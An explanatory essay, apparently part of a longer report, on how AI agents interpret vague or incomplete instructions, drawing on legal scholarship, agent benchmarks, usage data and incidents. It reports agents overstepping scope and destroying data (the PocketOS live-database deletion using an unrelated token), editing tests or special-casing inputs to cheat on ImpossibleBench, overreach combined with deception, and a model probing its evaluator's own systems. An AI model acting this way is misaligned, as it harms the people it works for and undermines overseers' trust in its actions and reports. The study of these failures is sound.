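The 2025 version had a harder example. A user tells the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI counts starting at once as a violation. Some users would find the preferred reply irritating, since they had plainly asked for deletion. The reply also doesn't ask which emails the user means, though "old" emails "from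 the last 6 months" could be all promotional emails from that period or only the older ones.

The 2025 text was also unclear about apparent mistakes. One passage said the model should typically ignore instructions it suspects are mistaken. Another said it should ask before any potentially costly action if the user might have left out a "not" or contradicted himself. These passages are compatible if the model ignores an apparent mistake when little is at stake and asks when the action could do harm, but readers have to infer this.

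### Lawyers consider AI agents

Companies can write rules like these however they wish. Legal scholars have been asking whether the much older rules for human agents would work as well.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on economists' work on principals and agents and on the common law of agency. Kolt finds that they identify the right problems: an AI agent may know things its user doesn't, it has discretion, and it may not be loyal. But he thinks the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on systems whose decisions are hard to interpret and that operate at great speed and scale. He argues for new technical and legal arrangements to make agents visible and to settle who is liable for them.

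*AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, compares implied authority, which lets a legal agent do what its instructions leave unsaid, with the computer science problem of making a system behave well when its objective is incomplete. Both fields accept that nobody can specify everything, and want the agent to do what the principal wants and no more. But Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have given too little thought to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. For example, a shopping agent might take "find me a decent pair of boots" as permission to buy from a shop that pays its developer a commission. The wording allows this, so testing whether the agent understood the instruction's words would not reveal its disloyalty.

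*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt and others, sets out three ways to use law in designing AI systems. Developers can train systems to obey the content of the law, borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide how systems reason, or use legal concepts as a blueprint for trust and cooperation. The second is the most relevant to unclear instructions. Asking what harm a rule was meant to prevent, for example, does not depend on who applies the rule. But rules about authority and blame were designed for people, and some of their assumptions do not hold for AI.

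### Nothing to lose

A commission agent who misread an order in the 1860s could end up owning a shipload of sugar. An employee who misreads her instructions can lose her job, and a lawyer can lose her licence. Under the 1958 Restatement, an agent who should have noticed an ambiguity guessed at its own risk. An AI agent has no money, job or licence to lose, so the user bears the loss from a wrong guess unless he can recover it from the developer or from the business that supplied the agent.

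The standard of conduct can still carry over without the penalty. A developer can train a model to ask when a careful agent would have asked, and lower its score when it guesses. The developer will do this only if customers, courts or regulators make failures to ask costly, which is one reason Kolt's question about liability matters.

French judges in the 1790s, and Italian judges more recently, referred questions to higher authorities partly to protect themselves. An AI agent has no career to protect, so it lacks this bad reason for asking, but training that punishes wrong actions more than needless questions could produce the same habit.

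### Well read, but new to the house

Lieber's servant could fetch soup meat on a few words because he knew the household's butcher and its usual cuts. A language model has far more information than he did about butchers in general, but it starts with none about this one. Its fluency can hide that gap, because an agent that writes like an experienced employee doesn't prompt its principal to explain more, as a new employee does when she asks where the backups are kept.

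Memory can give an AI agent some knowledge of its principal's habits, but the 2026 Spec treats such knowledge with caution. KIberblick lists the risks that the model should weigh against the benefit: the information may be out of date, misunderstood, or wrong for the audience. For example, a servant who has shopped for a family for ten years notices when the children leave home, but an agent working from a stored note that the family likes large joints of meat may not.

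### Thousands of copies

Suppose 10,000 principals give the same ambiguous instruction, and any agent has a 2% chance of misreading it. If 10,000 people carry it out independently, about 200 will get it wrong, and the total will rarely fall outside 170 to 230. If every principal instead uses the same model, and all the copies read the instruction alike, the average number of errors is still 200, but there is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance of 10,000.

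Real systems fall between these extremes, because the copies see different files and their outputs vary. But even partial agreement makes a bad outcome much worse. A firm that can restore 300 customers' files in a week can cope with 200 scattered mistakes every time, but not with 10,000 at once. A second opinion is also less useful from another copy, which may misread the words in the same way.

The threshold formula covers one decision at a time, so it does not show when many copies of a model are making the same error. An individual principal sees only a single odd mistake. Only the developer, or a business running many copies, can notice the pattern. Either can also reach every copy with one correction, which no human employer can do. A reading that is a reasonable risk for one clerk may therefore be worth checking when a model is about to apply it everywhere, ideally by asking a single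 question of someone who can settle it for all the copies.

### Quick questions and slow answers

Employees tend to save their questions for things that matter, because asking takes some of their own time and may make them look foolish. An AI agent can write a question in a second and loses nothing by asking, so nearly all the burden falls on the person who has to answer. The agent will disregard that burden unless its developer makes it take the burden into account.

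Waiting for an answer also has different consequences for an agent than for a human employee. If a clerk is idle for half an hour, the employer still pays for that time. An idle agent costs almost nothing, even though it could have done a great deal in the same half hour. Its waiting matters if the principal gets the result later than he needs it. An agent that finishes a day's work in ten minutes can often wait until morning for an answer and still be early, but it can't do that if the job is a migration scheduled for midnight.

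The person available to answer may also lack the authority to change the instruction. A legal agent usually knows whose instructions count, but an AI model may be following rules from OpenAI, a developer and a user at once, often with only the user in the conversation. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer has set the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints and withholds solutions, and the pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. Asking the pupil to confirm would be pointless, because he can't release the model from the developer's instruction. If the developer's instruction were unclear, nobody present could explain it. The model would then be in much the same position as a trustee reading a dead settlor's deed, except that the developer is alive but absent from the conversation.

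### Reasonable by whose standard?

Courts have had centuries to work out how a reasonable broker or banker would read an instruction, but nobody has settled who counts as the Restatement's reasonable person when the agent is an AI.

The standard for judging an agent might be a competent human doing the same job. But an agent may have opened 4,000 files in a few minutes, including one that explained what "old" meant in its instructions. A human would probably never have seen that file, so it isn't obvious whether a court should treat the agent as having had notice of what it said. The standard might instead be a typical model, but that would excuse any mistake that most models make, including one they all learned from the same data.

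OpenAI's 2025 version had the model apply a reasonable-person test to users, assuming that their goals and preferences were like those of "an average, reasonable human being", so that it could skip trivial questions. This helps with ordinary requests. Instructions override the assumption, but a principal with unusual wishes may not think to state them.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Luxi He and colleagues, studies this problem by measuring how consistently a panel of language models applies the same written rules, rather than by imagining one reasonable reader. The researchers used 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. When the models disagreed, the rule's wording had left room for more than one reading, and a developer who trained a model on that rule could not be sure which reading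 it would learn.

He and his colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to rewrite ambiguous rules so that the panel disagreed less, as a legislature amends an unclear statute. The second was to leave the rules unchanged and give the models instructions for interpreting them, like the canons that guide judges. Each remedy made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

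OpenAI's Spec contains some rules of interpretation like these. Under the 2025 version, the model was to presume good intentions when a request was ambiguous, and to do nothing if two root rules conflicted. A principal could write a similar rule for an agent: "If one reading destroys something and the other doesn't, take the one that doesn't." An agent with two sets of backups could then apply that rule while its principal was asleep.

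The experiment measured whether the models agreed with one another, but a principal also needs them to reach the intended reading. A canon that defined "old" as "created before this year" would make every model on the panel choose the same backups, and they would all be wrong if the principal meant the backups of the old server.

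## What do AI agents do when instructions are incomplete?

Developers' rules describe how a model should read an instruction. Two benchmarks from 2026 show what agents do when researchers deliberately make instructions vague or leave something out. Usage data from Anthropic show how agents behave in everyday work, where a person is usually there to answer a question or step in.

### Guessing at the target

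Ji and colleagues released the UnderSpecBench benchmark in July 2026. It has 69 families of tasks from the routine work of running software systems, such as deleting a stale branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a real incident, a published security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool, and has one correct action.

For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others by swapping phrases, for a total of 2,208 wordings across all families. The versions differ in how clearly the user states the action (four levels), how precisely the user identifies its object (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system (two levels). At the vaguer levels, the user might say "the old one" when several objects fit. The files, tools and correct action are the same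 in all 32 versions, so any difference in behaviour should come from the wording.

The agents worked in isolated containers with approval prompts switched off. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. A run counted as safe only if the agent did the right thing to the right object and nothing more. The agent overstepped if it changed another object or used a broader operation than the task needed.

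Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract presents the higher range as a share of all runs, but the detailed results confirm the introduction, which applies it only to runs in which the agent acted. For example, OpenAI's Codex harness acted safely in 15.5% of all runs and overstepped in 32.6%, so it acted in 48.1% and overstepped in 67.8% of those.

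| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

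Agents rank differently depending on whether overstepping is measured as a share of all runs or only of runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 ties for the lowest share of the runs in which it acted, but it overstepped most often overall because it almost never held back. The share of all runs matters more to a principal who hands over a batch of vague instructions, since an agent that stops to ask does no damage.

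Asking more often did not always reduce overstepping. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its own harness as in OpenCode, but it overstepped in about the same share of all runs. In its own harness it took fewer safe actions and stopped at the planning stage less often, so the extra questions seem to have replaced those outcomes more than they replaced overstepping.

Vagueness about the object did the most harm. When the instruction identified the object uniquely, 67.9% of actions were safe. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were safe, and three quarters affected a wrong object. Yet the agents were only a little less willing to act, with the share of runs in which they acted falling from 70.9% to 59.5%. In the logs, they picked a plausible object from what they could see and went ahead, as an agent might if it found two sets of old backups and deleted the one that looked older. Vagueness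 about the action mattered less, with safe actions falling from 50.9% to 29.4%, because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what the user wants done.

### Why danger did not slow the agents down

Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording suggested a contained system and 64.0% when it suggested a shared or live one. The largest drop among the five pairings was five percentage points. When agents did act, about 42% to 43% of their actions were safe in either case. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs.

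The threshold formula implies they should have been much more reluctant. In the backups example, the more serious mistake raised the confidence needed to act without asking from 75% to 98%. An agent that followed this rule even roughly would have stopped more often on live systems, unless it was nearly certain of its reading or too doubtful to act even where a mistake would be less serious.

Ji and colleagues explain the result by whether the agent has a clear question to ask. If the object is unclear, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. Mentioning the live system makes a mistake more serious, but it doesn't remove any information from the instruction, so there is no obvious missing detail to ask about. To respond sensibly, the agent would have to notice that a doubt it would ignore on a test system now matters. These agents seem to have reacted to gaps in the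 instruction without weighing the consequences of a wrong guess.

The pattern of questions fits this explanation. Agents asked steadily more often as the object became vaguer. But as the intended action became vaguer, the share of runs in which Claude Code with Haiku asked a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1% at the third level, then fell to 49.6% at the last. Perhaps so little of the instruction remained by then that the agent had nothing definite to ask about.

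Other explanations are possible. The danger cue had only two levels and appeared only in the instruction, while the system the agent inspected stayed the same. Claude Code with Haiku did ask somewhat more often when the stakes sounded higher, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%. In ordinary products, the harness, not the model, often asks for permission before a risky command. A model that has learned to rely on that check may go ahead without asking when researchers turn it off.

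How often the agents exceeded their scope also depended on the type of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar work, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Tasks of the last two types go through settings that many services share, so an agent trying to change one service can easily change others. The infrastructure figure is based on only a few tasks. The benchmark also gives no credit for a defensible action that differs from the one the researchers chose. Two of the three models are small, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

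### A limit nobody mentioned

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, covers a wider range of office and computing work with newer models. Each of its 48 tasks has one version with full information and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. The researchers paired each of five models with each of four harnesses and ran every version three times per pairing, for a total of 20,160 runs.

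Completion and compliance were scored separately, always against the full version of the task, so an agent could break a rule that its own instructions didn't contain. Nobody replied to the agents' questions.

| What the instruction lacked | Completed the task | Kept within the limits | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | — |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
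| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Some of that fall reflects good behaviour, because an agent that asked what to produce and got no answer counted as not finishing. But many agents neither finished nor asked. With the GLM-5.3 model in the Codex harness, 112 runs with a missing goal stayed within the rules but left the job undone, and in 57 of those the agent had not asked for information.

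When the context was unclear, agents tended to search and seldom asked questions. They used an average of 66,600 more tokens per run than with full instructions, an increase of more than 60%. Tokens are fragments of text, and their number is a rough measure of how much a model reads and writes. The extra reading did not make up for the missing information. Searching is sensible if the files contain the answer, but much of the material here was irrelevant by design, such as archives and records from neighbouring teams.

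Unclear constraints, by contrast, cut compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1. When a constraint was missing altogether, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. Checking only whether agents finished their tasks would have missed these violations.

The 4.7% compliance figure makes the agents' behavior look worse than it was. In one task, the agent schedules a meeting, and the full instructions forbid it to open protected profiles. The tool that opens them carries a warning that it exposes private data and isn't needed. In the incomplete version, both the ban and the warning are gone, and the agent is told to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that then opened the readiness profile was doing what its instructions suggested. Under the American Law Institute's rules, authority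 depends on what the principal has communicated, so a human assistant with the same instructions would probably have had authority to open the profile.

The ambiguous version is a fairer test. Its instructions still forbid the agent to retrieve anything clearly secret, but they leave the agent to decide whether it needs the profile, which they describe as a way to check the final submission. A careful assistant would have had some reason to stop at that point. Agents stayed within the limits in fewer than half of these runs and asked a question in 5.8%.

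### Why agents rarely ask about limits

An agent with no goal soon has nothing to do, and one that hasn't been told which file to read has to choose one, so it discovers these gaps as it works. A missing limit on access doesn't interrupt the work. The agent can open the tool, read the data and finish the report with nothing prompting it to wonder whether it was allowed to look.

Calculating the value of a question doesn't help, because the calculation depends on the agent's own beliefs. If the agent gives almost no weight to the possibility that a step is forbidden, it will expect to gain almost nothing by asking about it. Suppose a company must keep last year's backups because of a lawsuit, and an agent is told to delete the old backups. If the agent finds only one set and no mention of the lawsuit, the instruction will seem complete. It would consider the harm of deleting the wrong set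 but leave out the harm of destroying evidence.

The agent could still ask, "Is there any reason I shouldn't delete these?" But it would have no more reason to ask that before this deletion than before any other, and a principal who heard it every time would soon stop thinking about the answer. Telling a model to ask when it is unsure therefore does little about hidden limits, because the agent isn't unsure. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the questions agents did ask would have recovered much unfinished work but prevented few violations. They advise users to state the limits before the goal or the context, much as an army commander marks a boundary on a map.

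In both benchmarks, agents asked most readily when they could not easily carry on. This may explain why the benchmarks' results on vague aims seem to conflict. In AM-Bench, agents asked the most questions when the goal was missing, while in UnderSpecBench, Claude Code asked less at the vaguest level of intent than at the level before it. Without a goal, an AM-Bench agent often had no result to aim for, whereas even the vaguest UnderSpecBench instruction still suggested something the agent could do.

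How often a model asks also depends heavily on its harness. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of incomplete tasks with the NullClaw harness and in 3.0% with OpenClaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead asked more often with OpenClaw (19.4%) than with NullClaw (10.5%). So a developer can't assume that a harness that makes one model ask more often will do the same for another.

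How well a model did with clear instructions did not reliably predict how well it did with unclear ones. The two OpenAI models did best of the five when they had full information but worst on the incomplete versions, where they finished the work within the limits in 13.6% and 17.0% of runs. DeepSeek's V4 Flash did best on the incomplete versions, at 24.8%.

### With a person at the keyboard

In Anthropic's data on 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 to early 2026, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more often on harder tasks, but their interruptions were less frequent than Claude's questions and rose more slowly.

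The company also had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their cause. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
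| To clear up a vague request | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, by hand | 7% |
| To check that it could go ahead | 11% | They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops was to clear up a vague request. The most common reason was a choice between approaches, which could be a real decision for the user or something Claude should have settled itself. Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections. In some of these cases, Claude probably should have asked for the information. In others, neither Claude nor the user could have known earlier that it would matter.

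These figures don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments, because nobody judged what it should have done in each session. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it acts, may have affected the count. Harder tasks also offer more occasions to ask, so a higher rate of questions doesn't prove that Claude knows when it is confused.

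As users gained experience with Claude, they relied less on checking each step beforehand and more on stepping in when something went wrong. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. The share of turns they interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%.

### Why the benchmarks and live use differ

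UnderSpecBench had no check to stop an agent's wrong guess from taking effect. During Anthropic's study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, so a user could catch a command aimed at the wrong folder. Anthropic's later test with planted dangerous commands showed that user approval is imperfect protection, and it has become less common since the company made an automated check the default instead. The benchmark's conditions now resemble ordinary use more than they did in February.

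A user who is present can also answer when Claude asks which approach to take, and the work then continues. In AM-Bench, the same question got no answer and the task counted as unfinished. Some of the benchmark's harnesses may also have discouraged questions. Codex, for example, ran in a mode meant for use without a person.

UnderSpecBench's instructions also differ from those people give at work. Only two of the 32 wordings in each family fully specify both the action and its object, whereas people at work often give clear instructions or have explained what they want earlier in the conversation. The possible damage differs too. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, a figure Anthropic regards as an upper bound.

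An agent can therefore have a high error rate on faulty instructions and still have a good record in daily use. Suppose one instruction in a hundred is as incomplete as those in the benchmark, and the agent oversteps on 30% of those incomplete instructions. Someone who delegates ten tasks a day would see an overstep about once a month, and most would be easy to fix. That person could easily conclude that the agent can be trusted and turn off the remaining checks.

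### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database and received the command to delete it. It is the best source for what the agent did to the system and what happened to the data. The closest source for what PocketOS had asked the agent to do is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered the data. Neither account quotes the original instruction.

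According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. Its standing rules prohibited guessing. They also prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. In both accounts, nobody told the agent to delete a database.

The agent filled in the rest itself. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The volume held live data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

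It is harder to establish why the agent thought this was safe. When Crane asked, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. News reports called this a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns and the current conversation, and may adopt an apologetic tone to please the user. It is plausible that the agent made this guess, but the only evidence is an explanation it wrote afterwards for someone who was angry with it.

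The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Crane believed the newer backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and that Railway later restored all the data. Crane also says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make that option obvious.

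Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of an instruction that failed to enforce its scope. That explains part of what happened, since nothing prevented the agent from reaching the live system. But the agent went well beyond choosing between two readings, because no reasonable reading of a task in the staging environment includes deleting a volume with a token created for something else. It could also have asked the obvious question of which credential to use. Requests for credentials or access made up 12% of Claude Code's stops in Anthropic's data.

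Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so a literal reading of the rule about destructive commands would not have settled the matter, but the rule's purpose plainly covered it. Railway has since changed the system that received the command so that users can undo a deletion within 48 hours, as they already could from its website. With that change in place, the same guess would probably have caused only a short outage, because Crane noticed the loss almost at once.

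## What evidence should send an agent back to its principal?

Being stuck is a poor test of whether to ask, because an agent can often carry on easily while doing the wrong thing. Seven other kinds of evidence might give it reason to return to its principal. The table varies the backups example so that each kind appears alone. In every row except the one about permanent harm, the server keeps deleted files for a week, so the principal can undo a mistake.

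| Evidence | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| Readings that lead to different actions | There are two sets of old backups. |
| A fact the principal seems not to know | There is one set, but last night's new backup failed, so the old set is the only good copy. |
| An apparent slip | The principal wrote "delete the 2052 backups", and the only set is from 2025. |
| An action outside scope | The agent's account can't delete the set, but a script on the disk contains an administrator's password. |
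| Harm that cannot be undone | There is one set and the instruction is clear, but this server doesn't keep deleted files. |
| A task that cannot be done as stated | The principal wants 500 GB freed by deleting only old backups, which take up 200 GB. |
| A reading that saves the agent work | The principal wants the new backups tested before the old ones go. A full test takes three hours, and a look at the file list takes a second. |

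### Readings that lead to different actions

The difference between two readings of an instruction matters only if it would change what the agent does. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), which tests instructions about objects in a three-dimensional scene, labels an instruction ambiguous only if the agent would have to ask for clarification or make a risky guess to carry it out. "Clean the table" is unambiguous by this standard, even though it doesn't specify how clean the table should be.

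A model can look for differences that matter by responding to the same request several times and comparing the results. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this for short programming tasks. It has a language model write several programs for one request and runs them on the same inputs. If any outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous. It then groups the programs by behaviour, shows the model one from each group and has it write questions about the differences. For instance, if the request is to sort a list, some programs may use ascending order and others descending, so the model should ask which order the user wants.

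The system flagged 140 of the 427 tasks in one benchmark. When ten participants answered the system's questions, the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved on the first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The participants could see test cases with the expected outputs, so they were better informed than many real users would be.

ClarifyGPT's rule is very sensitive. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) restates it in terms of entropy, which measures how spread out the programs' behaviour is. If a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the programs falls into group *i*, the entropy in bits is −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*. It is 0 if all the programs behave alike, about 0.47 if nine out of ten do, and 1 if they split evenly between two behaviours. ClarifyGPT asks a question whenever the entropy is above zero, so one odd program in ten triggers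 a question just as an even split does, even though that program may simply contain a bug. If each of ten programs independently has a 5% chance of a bug that changes its output, at least one will have such a bug in about 40% of clear tasks.

In *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model instead starts by listing questions it could ask, then drops any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and three programs for each answer, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs for each answer agree and the two majority results differ. Requiring this agreement makes a bug in one program much less likely to trigger a question. The model can then ask up to five of the questions it kept, skipping any that an earlier reply has settled.

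Fang and colleagues compared two methods for asking clarifying questions, CONTRA and ClarifyGPT, using four models on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Their benchmark lists the questions each task calls for. On average, 45.4% of CONTRA's questions matched one on the list, compared with 16.6% of ClarifyGPT's. CONTRA covered 38.0% of the listed questions and ClarifyGPT 28.3%. By the benchmark's standard, even the better method missed more than half of the questions it should have asked, and more than half of those it did ask were unnecessary.

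Before deleting any files, an agent can write ten plans and compare the lists of files they would change. If all ten would delete last year's backups, the agent is reading the instruction consistently, but not necessarily correctly, because the plans may all share one mistaken assumption. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, identifies silent assumptions as the most common failure when the agent gets only one turn. One example is always taking "clean up" to mean dropping incomplete records from the data. A model with that habit will probably show it in nearly every plan it writes.

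*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to pick a point that the request leaves open and have the model write two versions that differ on it, rather than rely on samples to disagree. For the backups, the agent would have to say what "old" could mean other than "from last year" and plan a deletion using that meaning. This doesn't help if the agent never thinks of the open point. The agent therefore has good reason to consider asking when samples disagree, but only weak evidence that it needn't ask when they agree.

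### Facts the principal may not know

A principal gives an instruction based on what he believes at the time. An agent has reason to doubt the instruction if it finds that something has happened since, or that something the principal assumed is false. Someone who orders the old backups deleted presumably thinks the new ones exist. If last night's backup failed, he would probably want to know before he loses the only good copy.

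But the agent can easily be wrong about what he knows. He may have seen the failure alert at breakfast and made another copy. So the agent should tell him the backup failed and let him decide, as agency law and OpenAI's rules would both have it do. Since he can recover the files for a week after deletion, the agent can delete them and put the failed backup at the top of its report.

A case unlike any the agent has handled before can also fall outside what the principal had in mind. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should escalate its first four-figure refund after processing thousands below $100. The principal has never shown how he wants large refunds handled. But novelty is an unreliable signal, because nearly every task is new in some way. A refund to a customer with an unusual surname is new too, but the principal wouldn't want to be asked about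 it. Principals can reduce the guesswork by listing in advance the facts they want to hear about, as military commanders do.

### Apparent slips

Some instructions contain a detail that can't be right, such as a date in the future or a file name that matches nothing. The agent then has to judge whether the principal made a mistake and what he meant. Suppose he tells it to delete the backups from 2052. If the only set is from 2025, the agent can delete that set and mention the correction. If there is also a set from 2022, it should ask which he meant, because he might have swapped two digits or mistyped one.

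An instruction can also look like a mistake just because the agent would have chosen differently. For example, a principal might tell an agent to delete the newest backups because they are infected with malware.

### Actions outside scope

An agent can often tell that it is about to leave its scope from a permission error, another team's name on a folder, or a password meant for a different job. Being sure of what the principal wants doesn't authorize it to continue. The agent that finds the administrator's password may be almost certain that the principal wants the backups gone, but somebody decided what its account could do, and using the password would override that decision.

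Reporting afterwards is a poor substitute for asking about scope, because an agent that knowingly goes too far may also leave that out of its report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of those cases involved both overreach and deception. METR was looking for bad cases, so that share can't be applied to ordinary work.

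A permission error can be a setup mistake, in which case asking the principal wastes a few minutes. Treating the absence of an error as permission is more dangerous, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

### Harm that cannot be undone

An agent that has no doubt about an order doesn't need to ask about it, even if the order is to destroy something permanently. A principal who writes "permanently delete last year's backups" has already made that decision. If the agent has some doubt and the destruction would be permanent, it needs to be more confident about the order before acting without asking.

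Agents can misjudge what is permanent. Sending an email changes no files, but the agent can't take it back once someone has read it. A deleted database may survive in a copy that the agent doesn't know about. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if a migration fails at midnight for lack of space.

Permanent harm seems uncommon even among the failures that users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 78.8% of them and as irreversible or critical in 3.4%. An agent that reserved its strictest threshold for permanent actions would probably not have to interrupt its principal often. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends restricting the agent to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer, for example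 by having it work on a snapshot of the system.

### Tasks that cannot be done as stated

If an agent is told to free 500 GB but may delete only 200 GB of backups, it can't reach the target within its permissions, however it reads the instruction. It could delete the backups and report that it fell short. It could also delete other files or change the script that measures free space, and either would look like success.

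For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately built tasks of this kind. They took problems from two coding benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests that check each solution, so that the tests contradicted the written task. In one problem, the agent must write a function that counts certain whole numbers. The right answer for the range from 10 to 20 is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In a second version of each problem, they kept the correct test and added another that contradicts it.

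In the main instructions, the researchers told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Only a solution that violated the written task could pass, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on real software repairs when researchers had altered one expected answer, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one altered answer, it cheated on only 2.9%. When the repair tasks had contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test's exact input or created an object that counted as equal to any text. Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy repair tasks than of hard ones, so they weren't cheating just because the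 work was too hard for them.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under looser wording and 1% under the strictest. On the repair tasks, stricter wording lowered it only from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues then let models that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The models already had instructions to stop, but the harness had kept returning failed tests and requiring more turns. GPT-5 and o3 seem to have needed a working way to stop as well as permission. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

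Handing the task back would have been right even if the tests had been correct and the written task out of date, because only the principal could decide which to change. An agent can also be wrong that a task is impossible, so it should report what it tried. If it keeps trying instead of returning the task, it can go far outside its scope. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

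### How cheating differs from misreading

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds three rates from a news report on the results, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

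| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

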